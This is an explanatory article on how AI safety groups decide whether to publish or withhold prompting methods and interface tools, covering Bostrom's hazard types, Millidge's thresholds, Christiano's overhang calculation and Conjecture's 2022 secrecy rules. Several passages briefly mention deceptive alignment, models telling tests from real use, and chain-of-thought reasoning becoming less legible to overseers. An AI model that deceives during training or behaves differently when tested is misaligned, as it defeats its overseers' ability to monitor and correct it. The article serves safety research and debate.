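# Infohazard policies and disclosure norms for language model prompting and interface techniques

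## What is being withheld, and why safety groups began to withhold it

An infohazard policy is a research group's set of rules for deciding which findings to publish and which to withhold because their spread could do harm. In AI safety, the concern is usually that a finding that helps someone build more capable AI may bring dangerous AI closer. Some of these findings are about how to train a model, and others are about how to use an existing one, such as a way of wording the input that draws out better answers, or software that gives a person more control over the output. Groups doing alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, found several ways of using models better and had to decide whether to tell anyone. Publishing could help other alignment researchers, but it could also help capabilities research, which is work that makes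 AI systems more able whatever its effect on safety. These groups mostly thought that AI was already advancing too fast.

### What counts as an infohazard

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In everyday use, "an infohazard" now means the information itself rather than the risk. Bostrom catalogued such harms but did not try to estimate how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Three of his categories fit prompting methods: idea hazards, attention hazards and template hazards.

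An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. In prompting, an example is the suggestion that a model does better at arithmetic if it writes out its working first, because someone who hears this can come up with the wording in minutes.

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to useful information that is already public. A person looking for a powerful technique has many possibilities to search through, and any hint about which are promising shortens the search. Suppose that blogs describe hundreds of prompting tricks, most of them worthless, and a respected laboratory lets slip that it relies on one of them. Every reader then knows which trick to try. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) barred staff at the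 AI safety company from letting outsiders learn of its interest in a published technique for training networks faster. Trying to conceal an idea can also draw attention to it, because a rival who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Template hazards fit less closely. Bostrom had in mind things that people learn by imitation, such as a firm's way of organising its work or a bad role model's habits. A recording of a skilled user working with a language model would be an example, because viewers can see when the user rewrites a prompt and which outputs the user discards, and can copy the practice without a stated rule.

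Bostrom also classified hazards by the damage they do. One of his categories, the development hazard, covers progress in a field that gives people new abilities with bad consequences, whether or not anyone is hostile. This category is relevant to prompting methods because a capabilities researcher can contribute to such harm simply by using a better method in ordinary work.

Calling a finding an infohazard does not settle what to do with it. In *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* (2020), Ben Pace, an administrator of LessWrong (an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety), argues that the term means only that the information can do damage. Pace sometimes lists a home address on public Facebook events, for example, because it helps friends find the house, even though it also helps burglars.

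People also use "infohazard" both for information that harms the person who hears it and for information that is harmless or even useful to each person who has it but does damage when many people have it. In an example of the first kind, Bostrom's father used to avoid the news so that he could watch the replay of a match without knowing the score, and his grandfather, who had seen it live, could not resist dropping hints. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to using one word for both kinds in *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* (2022), which gave the example of a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. The average person might gain from knowing it, if only by selling it, while society would much prefer that nobody knew. Yudkowsky wanted to keep "infohazard" for cases where the hearer would say "Don't tell me that", partly because the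 word had picked up mystical connotations that did not suit ordinary dangerous knowledge, and eventually proposed "exfohazard" for the rest. A commenter replied that people in biodefence already used Bostrom's broad meaning and should be allowed to keep it. Two weeks later Conjecture acknowledged both meanings and kept "infohazard" for information that speeds up AI development.

Under Yudkowsky's distinction, a prompting method is purely a collective hazard. Anyone who learns the method gains a better tool, so people won't avoid learning it as they would a spoiler. All the restraint has to come from those who already know it.

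### Base models, prompts and branching interfaces

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training to act as an assistant. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that users could give GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, tasks purely in text, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). To get a translation, the user writes several French sentences with their English versions, then one more French sentence, and lets the model continue.

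A base model given a question will not necessarily answer it. *Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023) points out that correct answers are only a small fraction of the ways a document that opens with a question might continue. The wording of the input therefore matters a great deal. A prompting method is a way of wording or arranging the input that changes what the model can do without retraining it.

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) tested a translation prompt that contained only the label "French:", the sentence to translate, and the label "English:". On Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, this prompt scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Their reproduction of OpenAI's format scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. On the smaller Babbage, the ten-example prompt still scored higher, by 25.1 to 23.5, and they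 tested only this one task, so the results do not establish a general rule. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples in a prompt often teach the model nothing new and mainly help it locate a task it has already learned. If they are right, the model already had the ability, and the user's problem was elicitation, which means getting a model to show the full extent of what it can do.

Chain of thought, the best-known prompting method, gets the model to write intermediate steps before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this by putting worked solutions into the prompt. One of their test questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in the prompt gave only a final answer. When the example included the steps, the model wrote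 that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models they tested.

The order and content of the steps seem to matter. When Wei and colleagues had the model print a row of dots instead of reasoning, or give its reasoning after the answer, it performed about the same as without the method. They also found that the method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters (weights). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this threshold has since fallen as developers train models for this kind of reasoning.

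Worked examples take some effort to write. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced them with one sentence, "Let's think step by step." They ran the model once to produce the reasoning, then again with that reasoning added to the prompt and a short phrase asking for the final answer. With an instruction-trained version of GPT-3, the sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic set MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%, and the sentence brought no gain on commonsense questions.

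An interface technique changes how a person works with the model, not the prompt. Because the model draws tokens at random, the same passage yields a different continuation each time. A branching interface keeps several of these continuations, shows them as a tree, and lets the user continue from any of them, so the user directs the text that the model writes. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) described one for writing fiction, and later users know the approach best from a tool named Loom. If the interface offers five continuations at each of four points, a user who picks one each time reads twenty short passages and chooses one of 5⁴ = 625 possible paths.

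When a model gives one token more than 99% of the probability, branching to a different token produces nonsense. Reynolds and McDonell therefore suggested drawing distinct tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold, so that the tree splits only where the model has several plausible continuations. They had little evidence that the interface helped. Five test users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with it, and three reported a new sense of creative freedom.

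### Secrets of use and secrets of training

Laboratories have kept secrets about training for years, for ordinary commercial reasons among others. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, noted that developers no longer generally disclosed the techniques behind their newest models. Such secrets have a natural protection. GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train as the original GPT, and most of the innovations along the way, as Bowman described them, concerned the engineering of very large computing jobs. A competitor who learns a trick of that sort still needs the machines, the data and the staff. One who has not learned it is unlikely to hit on it by accident, since the experiments that would reveal it are themselves expensive. (This is less true of a trick that speeds up training at every scale, which a small team could test.)

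A prompting method is hard to keep secret because anyone with access to the model can stumble on it, and copying it only requires typing a sentence. In early 2021, Reynolds and McDonell could not compile everything people had already found, because users of OpenAI's API and of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were trading techniques on blogs and social media. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that chain of thought was discovered independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. Results can also reveal a method, since showing someone an impressive transcript often means showing them the prompt. Branching interfaces are somewhat better protected because somebody has to write the software, but a screenshot is enough to reveal the idea.

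Withholding a prompting method only delays its spread until other people discover it independently. The length of the delay depends on how many others are experimenting and how unusual the method is. Conjecture's published examples of infohazards all concerned ways to train models faster, which are easier to keep secret than prompting methods.

Keeping a prompting technique secret can also become pointless because developers build the technique into the model. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) describes modern models that write out their steps unprompted, having learned from training data full of step-by-step solutions. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how this changes the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting. The most accurate of their 36 models, a commercial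 one with its reasoning mode off, gained 16.0 points from chain of thought compared with being forced to answer directly, but only 2.7 compared with being asked to. The larger figure is roughly the benefit of the written reasoning, while the smaller is closer to what a user now gains by knowing to ask for it. Disclosing the technique would reveal even less of use on flagship models, where users can no longer switch reasoning off.

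### The dilemma

A method may help alignment research, speed up capabilities research, or, as is common, do both. Chain of thought does both. Wei and colleagues observed that written steps offer a view of how a model might have reached its answer and a place to look for mistakes, although they do not fully reveal the computation behind it. This is useful to alignment researchers, but the same steps also raise the model's score in mathematics, and publishing the method makes both benefits available to everyone.

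Safety groups could end up holding such methods without looking for them. Conjecture expected alignment research to produce, as a by-product, insights into making AI more capable. Kees and Janus wanted to build tools that made alignment researchers more productive, and had to expect that capabilities researchers could use them too. They described alignment work as wordier and more philosophical, with less trial and error, and hoped this difference was large enough for some tools to favour it. Yet they regarded this as the weakest part of their plan. Informal barriers, such as avoiding public demonstrations, seemed likely to be least effective for the most useful tools.

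Christiano thought the case for silence was weaker than many in the field supposed. Leaving methods undeveloped creates an overhang, meaning abilities that existing models have but current methods do not yet draw out. A small investment later could release those abilities all at once, when models are stronger and the surprise more dangerous. On this view, some progress now slows progress later. Christiano was writing about information on what models can do, especially language model agents (programs that call a model repeatedly to pursue a goal), and still opposed deliberately speeding up agents for the sake of safety. The disagreement with the advocates of secrecy is therefore narrower than it first looks, and concerns how much acceleration is acceptable in exchange for other people's understanding.

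OpenAI's researchers described GPT-3 in May 2020, and users were soon trading prompts. Conjecture published its infohazard policy on 29 July 2022. Kees and Janus posted *Cyborgism* on LessWrong in February 2023. The argument about sharing became more public that summer, and on 31 July Christiano published a defence of sharing at the request of ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities. In 2025 and 2026 evaluators and AI laboratories have faced the same choice about what to share, and some report on their models while withholding methods or evidence.

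## Judging whether a method is worth withholding

A group that finds a better way to prompt a model first has to check whether the method is new and powerful enough for secrecy to be worth the trouble. If it is, the group can weigh the harm of publishing against the good. People in AI safety argued over both steps in the second half of 2023. A critic of secrecy proposed the strictest tests, and Christiano did most of the calculations.

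### Threshold tests

In August 2023 Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who had worked at Conjecture, proposed that people should call a finding infohazardous only when they have strong empirical evidence of four things:

- It advances capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
- It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
- The machine-learning community does not already know about it.
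- It has no bearing on safety, so that publishing it would serve capabilities research alone.

Millidge had seen people keep ideas secret that turned out to have been in the literature for years, and wanted to curb the habit. The proposal still held that someone who found a completely new way to train models a hundred times faster should generally not share it.

All four conditions have to hold, so a group that is unsure about any of them should publish. One objection is that this rule puts the burden of proof on secrecy, even though a group can publish a withheld method later but can't take back a published one. The objection is serious for a secret about training, because a proper test at scale may cost millions. It matters less for a prompting method, because the group can gather its evidence within days by comparing the new prompt with a plain one on a few hundred questions from several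 benchmarks and searching the places where users trade prompts.

Suppose a group had applied these conditions to chain of thought at the end of 2021. The gain on the largest models was well above that of a median paper. Whether the field already knew of the method is arguable, since GPT-3 users had been sharing it and researchers had just described a "scratchpad" on which a model wrote intermediate results. But the method would certainly have failed the condition about safety, because a reader can check written steps, so under Millidge's rule the group should have published.

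It would give the same answer for any method with a real use in alignment research, even if that use is small compared with the gain in capabilities. Those are the methods that safety groups find hard to judge. The four conditions therefore describe the clearest case for secrecy fairly well, but they don't settle the mixed cases, where the use in alignment research still has to be weighed against the gain in capabilities.

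An alignment researcher who replied on LessWrong objected to the conditions as a general rule, while granting that they might have been an improvement where Millidge worked. One of the researcher's complaints was that people should decide what to say, to whom and in what setting, rather than ask whether the information is infohazardous. If an unknown person correctly predicts the next great change in AI, nothing happens, because unknown people make such predictions all the time. A prominent researcher giving a keynote at NeurIPS is in a different position, as is anyone who controls funding or releases code that others can run at once. This seems correct for prompting methods, since a technique can sit unread in a forum comment for a year and then spread in a day once a well-known laboratory posts the same description with a chart.

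In the reply, the researcher also rejected the demand that a finding already work at scale, and imagined a world with modern aircraft but no rockets. The first rockets would fly worse than the aircraft, and for a long time would not fly at all, because nobody had yet invented the fuel. Inventing it would be important progress, but would not improve any aircraft. The researcher was thinking of theoretical neuroscience, where people build unimpressive models of small parts of the brain, each a step towards a recipe for very capable AI.

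This objection has less force for prompting, since a prompt is written for an existing model and either changes its output or doesn't. It still has some force, because chain of thought at first helped only very large models. A group that tried it on a small model in 2021 would have seen no gain and no reason to withhold it. A better test would compare models of several sizes to see whether the gain grows with size. If it does, the method may matter more on the next model than on any the group can access.

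Finally, the researcher suggested asking whether capabilities researchers would work the idea out and publish it anyway before AI became transformative. If so, the group might withhold the idea and work on something else until they did, even if that set alignment back somewhat. This policy also makes sense if the idea is wrong.

The reply pointed readers to a post on "tech trees", apparently *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*. Tech trees are the branching diagrams in strategy games where each invention unlocks others. The post describes a toy game in which players unlock a technology faster when it is more strongly connected to ones they already have, and some branches end in superintelligent AI. Whether research does good or harm then depends on how it connects to everything else people are working on. A group therefore can't tell whether a prompting method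 is "pure capabilities" from the prompt alone and has to guess what other people will build on it.

### Putting a size on the gain

A rule such as "more than the median paper" needs a common unit, because ten points on a mathematics benchmark and ten points on a reading test are not the same amount of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a model of the same family would need compute C′ to reach that score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the enhancement raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

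The estimate for chain of thought comes from comparing models in Google's PaLM family. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 62-billion-parameter model with chain of thought scored higher than the 540-billion-parameter model without it. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size. Chain of thought therefore improved performance by at least as much as a ninefold increase in training compute (540/62 ≈ 9). The gain varied a great deal by task. On a letter-joining task, the 8-billion-parameter model with chain of thought outscored the 540-billion-parameter model without it, a gain equivalent to more than 67 times the compute, while on several commonsense benchmarks the gain was smaller than 9 times. Putting solved examples in the prompt was equivalent to more than 26 times the compute on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding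 tests, but only about 2 times on two other benchmarks.

Often no convenient pair of models exists, so Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. On one mathematics test, about 200 times more compute raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. A better way of training the program that picked among candidate answers raised it by 8 points. On that assumption, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20) ≈ 8 times the compute. More generally, if R times the compute adds P points, an enhancement that adds g points has a compute-equivalent gain of R^(g/P).

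Because g/P is an exponent, small errors in the slope become huge errors in the estimated gain. When Davidson and colleagues applied the straight-line assumption to a version of PaLM that had extra training on scientific text and took a majority vote over many answers, they got a gain of 1,200,000 on a hard mathematics benchmark. They did not believe such figures. A large gain can also arise just because extra compute does little for the benchmark, and the inventors of an enhancement may have picked benchmarks that make it look good. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and trusted the general pattern more than any one number.

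The figures for chain of thought are also out of date. A 2023 repeat of the calculation on newer models already showed smaller gains, and knowing the technique is worth even less now that models reason in steps unprompted.

The conversion is still useful for checking Millidge's condition about size if a group calculates it for several benchmarks. It does not show how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive, because more training improves a model at nearly everything, while many enhancements improve it at one kind of task.

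Davidson and colleagues also looked at what enhancements cost. Prompting needs no extra training, although chain of thought can make each answer up to ten times as expensive to produce. The compute for training GPT-4, by contrast, cost an estimated $50 million. They worried that such low costs could let a wide range of people extend the abilities of the strongest models. The low costs also mean that many people could find any given trick.

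### Days lost now and days gained later

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano argued that if publishing a method brings powerful AI closer, slower progress later makes up for some of the lost time. He was writing about language model agents, where he feared an overhang. Companies were investing billions of dollars in scaling up models. If they invested only millions in agents, and agents mattered to overall performance, easy improvements would pile up until someone made them all in a short time. Making some of those improvements now leaves fewer to make then. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by a day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

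He also thought that a day when AI systems are very powerful will be worth about twice as much as a day now, and in many cases much more. He expected that many more people would be working on the risks by then, and that they would be able to study failures in systems close to the ones that worry them.

A short formula, which Christiano did not write down himself, puts these estimates together. Let d be the number of days of acceleration, c the share of them that the world regains, v the worth of a later day measured in present days, and B the benefit of better understanding, also in present days. Publishing loses d days now. It returns cd days later, each worth v, and it brings the benefit B. So:

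net value = −d + cdv + B = d(cv − 1) + B

With Christiano's central guesses, c = 0.5 and v = 2, the product cv is 1 and the acceleration term vanishes, whatever d is. The half-day that comes back is worth exactly the day that went. The decision then depends only on B. Other values of c and v give the following results for each day of acceleration, before counting B:

| Share regained (c) | Later day worth 1 (v = 1) | Later day worth 2 (v = 2) | Later day worth 4 (v = 4) |
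| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Acceleration breaks even when c = 1/v. With v fixed at 2, Christiano's range for c gives results from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. We therefore can't tell from his numbers whether speeding up agents is good or bad, and he described himself as ambivalent.

The value of c depends on what kind of progress someone speeds up. Christiano pointed out that c must average zero across all kinds, because speeding up everything by one day brings the end point exactly one day closer. Areas with little investment have a positive c, since they have the most room to expand later. He expected c to be above zero for software in general and well below zero for improvements in computing hardware, where a negative value means that acceleration now leads to more acceleration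 later. Prompting methods are cheap software, so by this reasoning their c should be towards the favourable end.

He illustrated the same mechanism by imagining that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. He thought the world would have been safer, because spending would already have been so high that developers could not easily have multiplied it again. But he thought general acceleration in 2023 was harmful on balance, partly because society had begun to invest seriously in understanding the AI it had.

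Some readers thought that c might be much lower. One commenter pointed out that people who work on agents now also learn how to build them, so although the overhang shrinks, they will be better at exploiting what remains when the next model arrives. Christiano did not accept a similar argument about momentum, but he admitted that a proper answer would be long and did not give one. Nobody in the exchange had measured c. It is probably the weakest number in the calculation, and the result is sensitive to it.

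A v above 1 has somewhat better support. Christiano observed that policy responses seem to follow what AI systems can do, and judged that a day of policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier. He expected the value of a day to double several more times, and two doublings would make v equal to 4. He thought the opposing view, that most useful policy research comes from altruists who would have worked on AI whatever the models could do, was implausible because the amount of research had grown along with the models. The argument assumes that the extra days arrive while people can still use them. Another commenter noted that it wouldn't reassure someone who thinks the very next jump in capabilities might be fatal.

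### How independent discovery limits the stakes

The formula needs a value for d, and prompting methods have a natural ceiling. If other people would find the method in T days, publishing it today brings it forward by T days and no more. Suppose that, once everyone has the method, AI research runs faster by a fraction s. After T days, the world with early publication is ahead by sT days' worth of research at the old speed. The other world then gets the method too, and at the new speed would need sT/(1 + s) days to make up the difference. So:

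d = T × s/(1 + s)

This is always less than T, and when s is small it is close to sT. For a method that speeds up research by 1% and that others would find in 100 days, it is about one day.

Independent discovery limits the benefits of publishing in the same way. Alignment researchers who would have had the method in 100 days anyway gain only 100 days' use of it. If the benefit builds up at a steady rate, d and B both grow in proportion to T, so T affects the size of the total but not whether it is positive or negative.

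People have drawn opposite conclusions from the likelihood that others will find the same method. Christiano took the repeated discovery of chain of thought as a reason to worry less about publishing, while the researcher who replied to Millidge took the prospect of someone else publishing as a reason to stay quiet and wait. Both are right about the effect they considered, because a short T reduces both the harm of publishing and the benefit lost by staying quiet.

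A short T does count against secrecy in one respect, because a secrecy procedure takes staff time from the first day. One participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed asking whether withholding the idea would delay capabilities research by more months than the secrecy procedures would delay alignment research, given that the capabilities side has ten to a hundred times as many researchers. If others will find a trick in a few weeks, withholding it can delay capabilities research by at most a few weeks, and probably by a few hours.

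All this assumes that somebody else would find the method. In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader treated this as the main question and contrasted two projects. Evaluators might carefully test the kind of agent that hobbyists are certain to build within weeks, which adds little danger whatever one thinks about overhangs. Or they might build a much better agent that nobody else would have tried, in which case T is large and every dispute about c and v matters. A short, natural phrase such as "think step by step" plainly belongs with the first project. A branching interface that took a skilled user a year to refine might belong with the second.

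### What the public gains from knowing

Christiano's case for releasing information about what agents can and can't do centred on the benefit B. This information included test tasks, scores, accounts of strengths and weaknesses, and details of agent design that are hard to separate from the results. Developers who underestimate their own systems take too few precautions. Arguments about a laboratory's security, for example, usually depend on how much harm a stolen model could do, and therefore on what the model is capable of. Even cautious developers can go wrong by assuming that a model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano thought that governments respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities, and that clearer evidence makes reckless positions harder to defend. He believed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

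The same information also attracts investment and gives researchers ideas, but he expected this to matter less. The people most eager to scale up AI were already pushing hard enough to run short of chips and trained staff, so a little more enthusiasm would not speed them up much. They also had the least to learn, because they used the models every day. Most of the new understanding would go to people outside the field. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing capability information are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration it causes.

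That guess covers machine learning in general, not just agents, and its estimate of the loss already allows for the days regained later. In the formula, B is 5 to 10 times d(1 − cv). This only makes sense when cv is below 1, since the net loss is zero at c = 0.5 and v = 2. If the acceleration causes a net loss equivalent to one present day, sharing is better by four to nine days. Sharing would still be better if Christiano had overestimated the benefit threefold. If he had overestimated it more than tenfold, sharing would be worse anywhere in his range.

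The ratio does not carry over unchanged to prompting methods. A government or a security team can learn what a model can do from a high score. The wording of the prompt that produced the score adds little to their understanding, but it may be the only part a competitor wants. A method has a large B of its own mainly when alignment researchers would use it, or when nobody would believe the score without seeing how to reproduce it.

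Openness about capabilities might also do harm by setting off a race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states competing to build a dangerous military technology, where each can move faster by giving up safety. In their model, states that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close may sacrifice safety to get ahead.

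The outcome depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. At zero decisiveness, each side is equally likely to win regardless of effort. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a race with low decisiveness is safe whatever the rivals know, because an edge is not worth the risk of an accident. As decisiveness rises, the race is at first most dangerous when each side knows only its own capability. Only in a highly decisive race is the danger greatest when everyone knows both sides' capabilities.

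Under this model, someone who wants to suppress evaluation results has to believe that a slight lead in AI nearly guarantees victory. Some people believe that, and for them B may be negative. Emery-Xu and colleagues advised against relying heavily on any single model, including theirs. In their model, rivals learn each other's level, not a method for raising it, so the result applies much more to publishing scores than to publishing prompts.

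### Whether readable agents are safer

Christiano was also relaxed about agents because he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. An agent of the 2023 kind breaks a task into steps that people can read, and at each step the model does roughly what a person would approve of. It doesn't need a measurable target that it might learn to game. Such a system can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, which he thought lowered the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. If he was right, better prompting and agent software have a safety benefit of their own, and B is larger for them than for other advances.

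The sharpest objection in the comments came from a reader who thought that sharing capability information was good overall. This reader expected developers to build agents by end-to-end reinforcement learning, which means training the whole system in complicated environments and rewarding it for results without specifying how to achieve them. The reader thought such agents would plan internally, that their written reasoning would be a less reliable guide to what they were doing, and that they would be among the hardest to align. The reader also knew of no fair task on which splitting the work among sub-processes beat a good prompt. Another commenter offered a possible counterexample in Voyager, a program that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft and did worse when its designers removed parts of the structure around the model.

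Christiano replied that he expected widening gaps between a model's snap answers, its answers with chain of thought, and its answers with tools. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. He clarified that he was talking about agents built mainly from chain of thought and readable sub-tasks. He also preferred training in which an overseer judges each action over training that rewards the action's consequences.

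Developers have since combined the two approaches. Models do their hardest work in long written chains of reasoning, as Christiano expected, but they learn to do so through reinforcement learning on results, as the commenter expected. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, gave an early public demonstration in January 2025 with its R1-Zero model. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format, but did not grade its reasoning. The model's score on a high-school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, but its reasoning became hard to read and mixed several languages. For R1, released at the same time, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted a slight loss of performance.

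The steps can still be read, but Christiano's reasons for trusting them have weakened. Developers do train on measurable targets, and training that rewards only the answer does not specifically favour legible steps. The argument that readable agents are safer should therefore get less weight in B today than he gave it in 2023. The rest of his argument does not depend on it. In the same exchange, he agreed that a person could favour sharing just because capability information is valuable in general, or just because better agents are safer.

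This history also affects d. Chain of thought began as a way of wording a prompt, and developers later trained it into models. In tech-tree terms, it was a prerequisite for a much larger advance. A group that estimates the effect of a new prompting method only from what users will do with it may leave out the larger part, which comes from developers training on its outputs.

### A worked example

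This example takes the benchmark's starting score and slope from Davidson and colleagues, and the central values of c and v from Christiano. The other numbers are invented. A small alignment group finds a prompt pattern that makes a model list its assumptions before it answers. The pattern raises the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 52% to 62%. The group expects others to find it in six months (180 days).

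The group starts with the threshold tests. If 200 times more compute adds 20 points on this benchmark, a ten-point gain is equivalent to 200^(10/20) ≈ 14 times the compute. That is nearly two years of growth if the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year. On two other benchmarks, however, the gain is one point and zero. The pattern works on the largest model that the group can use, and a search finds no earlier description. Alignment researchers could use the lists of assumptions to catch a model's errors, so the pattern fails Millidge's condition about safety, and under his rule the group should publish. The group is also small and few people read its blog, which makes publication less risky by the standard of the LessWrong reply. Since the method could help both capabilities and safety, the group goes on to weigh the two.

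The group guesses that wide use of the pattern would speed up AI research by 2%. Then d = 180 × 0.02/1.02 ≈ 3.5 days, far less than two years. It judges that six months' earlier use by alignment researchers is worth two present days, so B = 2. With c = 0.5 and v = 2, the acceleration term is zero and the net value is +2 days. If only a quarter of the lost time comes back (c = 0.25), the net value is 3.5 × (−0.5) + 2, or about +0.2. If none comes back (c = 0), it is −1.5. The group should publish if it thinks c is above roughly 0.22.

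Now suppose one member expects developers to train on the pattern's outputs, and puts the speed-up at 10% instead of 2%. Then d is about 16 days. At c = 0.5 the answer is still +2, but at c = 0.25 it falls to about −6, and the break-even value of c rises to 0.44. That is so close to Christiano's central guess that the group has no clear answer on these figures.

Changing the six months to one month would not help, since it would divide d and B by the same factor and leave the sign unchanged. Better benchmark scores would not help much either, because the members disagree about how other people will use the pattern and how much of the lost time will be recovered. They can't test either in the week before they have to decide.

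## Running a secrecy policy inside an organisation: Conjecture's 2022 rules

A group that cannot agree on whether to publish a method still has to settle who may hear about it in the meantime and who will make the decision. Conjecture wrote rules for both in 2022 and posted them online, so outsiders can see how a finding moves from the first private conversation to publication. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2020) had called for such guidelines in *Needed*, because it seemed unreasonable to expect every researcher to work out alone which results to publish and what to do with the rest.

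### From an open community to a company

The policy grew out of Connor Leahy's experience at EleutherAI, a volunteer community he co-founded in 2020 that built and released language models. Leahy, who was Conjecture's chief executive until 2026, said that EleutherAI had run into difficulties with infohazards. Its members delayed releasing some discoveries and never released others. He thought they had done this remarkably well, but a community that works in the open can contain information only up to a point.

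Conjecture, which formed in March 2022, could be stricter because it was a company with employees. Leahy also suggested why alignment work tends to produce capability gains. Poor alignment is arguably a main limit on how useful current models are, so progress on alignment would often make them more capable too. For example, a prompt that gets a model to do what the user meant also makes the model more useful.

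Before the policy came out, Leahy said that he wanted people to share information deliberately and that he was not trying to make publishing as hard as possible. Staff would keep new work private at first, take time to think, and publish if they found no reason against it.

The rules Conjecture published in July leaned further towards secrecy. Because a leak could contribute to a catastrophe, staff were to keep infohazards from anyone who did not need them, including people who could not use them. The rules dealt with accidental leaks and left spies to a later policy. They did not cover information that was merely embarrassing.

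Conjecture made the rules public so that outsiders could shame it if it broke them. It also hoped that organisations with similar rules would find it easier to trust each other with secrets, and that critics would suggest improvements.

### What the rules covered

Conjecture gave five examples of things that staff should presume to be infohazards if outsiders learned of them:

- code that trains networks faster
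- a new technique that trains networks faster
- a new and specific theory that leads to such techniques
- the fact that Conjecture has used, built or deployed a published technique for training networks faster
- the fact that Conjecture is interested in using, building or deploying one

All five concern faster training, and none resembles a prompting method or an interface. This is a little surprising, because the two people who published as Janus, the name on *Cyborgism*, worked at Conjecture until late 2022.

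Conjecture's rules apply to prompting methods and interfaces through one clause, under which any new technical or conceptual project that could "conceivably lead to capabilities progress" should start as secret. Read literally, this clause covers nearly all research on language models, including most alignment research.

Conjecture gave staff looser advice alongside the rules. An employee who thinks an idea would help alignment and has only a low chance of improving capabilities may discuss it without treating it as secret. So the same idea can be secret under the rule and open under the advice, depending on whether someone puts its chance of improving capabilities at 2% or 20%.

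One reader complained on LessWrong that the document described a process but didn't help readers decide whether to treat a given idea as infohazardous, and why. The reader guessed that Conjecture left this decision to project leads and its coordinator, or kept its criteria private. The complaint is fair, because a procedure can make sure that the right people talk before anyone publishes, but it won't settle a disagreement about how much a prompt speeds up AI research. Conjecture seems to have known this, since it promised to write better guidelines for the clause after trying it for some months.

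### Why so few people may know

Conjecture also kept secrets from its own staff, and justified this with a short calculation. If each of n people keeps the company's secrets with probability p, and they leak or don't leak independently of each other, then the probability that all of them keep the secrets is pⁿ. For 30 people, Conjecture gave results of 74%, 21% and 4% for individual reliabilities of 99%, 95% and 90%. The arithmetic is correct (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74, for instance), and the same formula shows what smaller groups gain:

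| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

Colleagues do not keep or leak secrets independently, though, because they share a culture, go to the same parties and use the same software. Suppose a company is equally likely to be careful, with everyone 99% reliable, or careless, with everyone 91% reliable. Each person is then 95% reliable on average, but the chance that all 30 keep the secrets is about 40%, nearly double the 21% in the table.

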